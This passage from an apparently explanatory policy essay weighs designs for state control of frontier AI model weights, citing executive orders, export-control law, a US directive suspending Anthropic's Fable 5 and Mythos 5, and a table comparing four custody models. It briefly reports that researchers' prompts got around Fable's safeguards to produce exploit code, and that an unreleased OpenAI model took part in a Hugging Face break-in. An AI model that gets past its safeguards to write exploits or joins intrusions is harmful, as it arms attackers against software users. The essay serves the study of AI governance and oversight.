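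Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a method closer to the removable core of an early atomic bomb. In experiments published in December 2025, they trained small models so that knowledge of a chosen subject collected in a particular group of weights, then deleted that group. A developer could in theory train one model, give the state the full version and sell the version without those weights. Unlike a bomb core, though, weights can be copied, and the developer could save the full set before deleting any.

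Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to keep out of a civilian model than skill at computer attacks, because translating a contract or writing a program doesn't require knowledge of how to grow a virus. Skill at attacking software is much harder to separate from skill at repairing it, and a civilian model without either would be far less useful to programmers, who are among AI developers' most important customers. Other military skills, such as planning and analysing intelligence, also depend on general reasoning that civilian customers want.

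Separate training would also cost much more. The state would have to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on a second leading model, and pay again when the civilian one overtook it. The design therefore suits narrow military models trained on secret data, and perhaps the most dangerous parts of biology. It is unlikely to keep a company from having an AI system as generally powerful as the state's.

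### Private custody under state authority

The remaining design leaves the weights with the company and gives the state powers over what the company does with them. A developer might have to report large training runs, let officials test a model before release, and withhold it if ordered to. Training and sales would otherwise continue as they do now.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that the order did not require particular tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

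Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section setting out this arrangement authorises the government to require a licence to develop or release a model.

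The 30 days were a compromise, as earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not judge how thorough the tests were.

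Ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on computer defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers.

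The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that all eight of the other models it tried, including one of its own smaller models, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also says the directive gave no details of the government's concern.

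Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

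The order issued four weeks earlier states only that its own section on AI models creates no licensing power, although it had seemed to rule out approvals. Commerce relied on export law, which lets it privately tell a company that a particular item now needs a licence. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular leading AI model.

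Export law probably doesn't allow this. The government can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a customer who sends Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the technology is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department could reply that customers might copy the model by distillation. The essay answers that the rules on releasing software to foreigners already exempt machine-readable code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

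The essay accepts that giving someone access to a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology. Existing law may therefore give the state more control over who possesses a model than over who uses it through the developer's computers.

Commerce cited a part of the export rules that deals with military intelligence in named countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks officials had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export-control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

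The restriction showed that the state can stop the sale of a model within hours without owning or possessing it. The state could do this because customers used Fable through computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled them. But the order was crude, because it was aimed at foreigners but also took the models away from Americans who were using them to defend computer systems.

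Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A statute could address much of the company's complaint by stating what officials must show, how quickly they must decide and where a company can appeal. It would also give the public some protection against officials who restrict a model for political reasons, which matters after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that spring.

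A better law on releases would still not cover models before their release. OpenAI had not yet released the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July. A company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, or have the weights stolen, without ever asking for permission to sell the model.

A newer White House accord, signed in September by the heads of six AI and chip companies, calls for controls on models during training as well as after release, with an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no legal requirements. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether to require reports of dangerous incidents and has until early February 2027 to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar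 Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI, like those for nuclear facilities, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Independent examiners would work inside the developers, much as Pentagon inspectors work in arms factories. They could see a dangerous checkpoint long before the company announced a product. They would have to understand the research, and recruiting them would probably be difficult, since NNSA has had trouble finding enough staff to oversee its own contractors. Someone would also need the legal power to stop a training run when an examiner found a problem.

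### The four designs compared

The first five rows of the table show who would have each power if the design worked as intended.

| | Government laboratory | Two keys | Separate models | Private custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | United States | Developer | Developer for the civilian model, United States for the restricted one | Developer |
| Possession | Contractor's staff, on government premises | Whoever hosts the approved machines | Each party has its own model | Developer, partly on rented computers |
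| Custody | Government, through the contractor | Shared | Each party for its own model | Developer, under state rules |
| Technical control | Contractor's staff, under federal supervision | Both parties together | Each party over its own model | Developer |
| Use authority | Government | Both parties, within agreed terms | Each party for its own model | Developer, unless the state forbids a use or release |
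| Where training happens | Government site | Protected site that both parties trust | Company site for the civilian model, government site for the restricted one | Company's own or rented data centres |
| Main weakness | It loses commercial revenue, or else lets copies out again | One unencrypted copy defeats the lock | The civilian model keeps many of the same abilities | The company can use or lose the model before the state acts |
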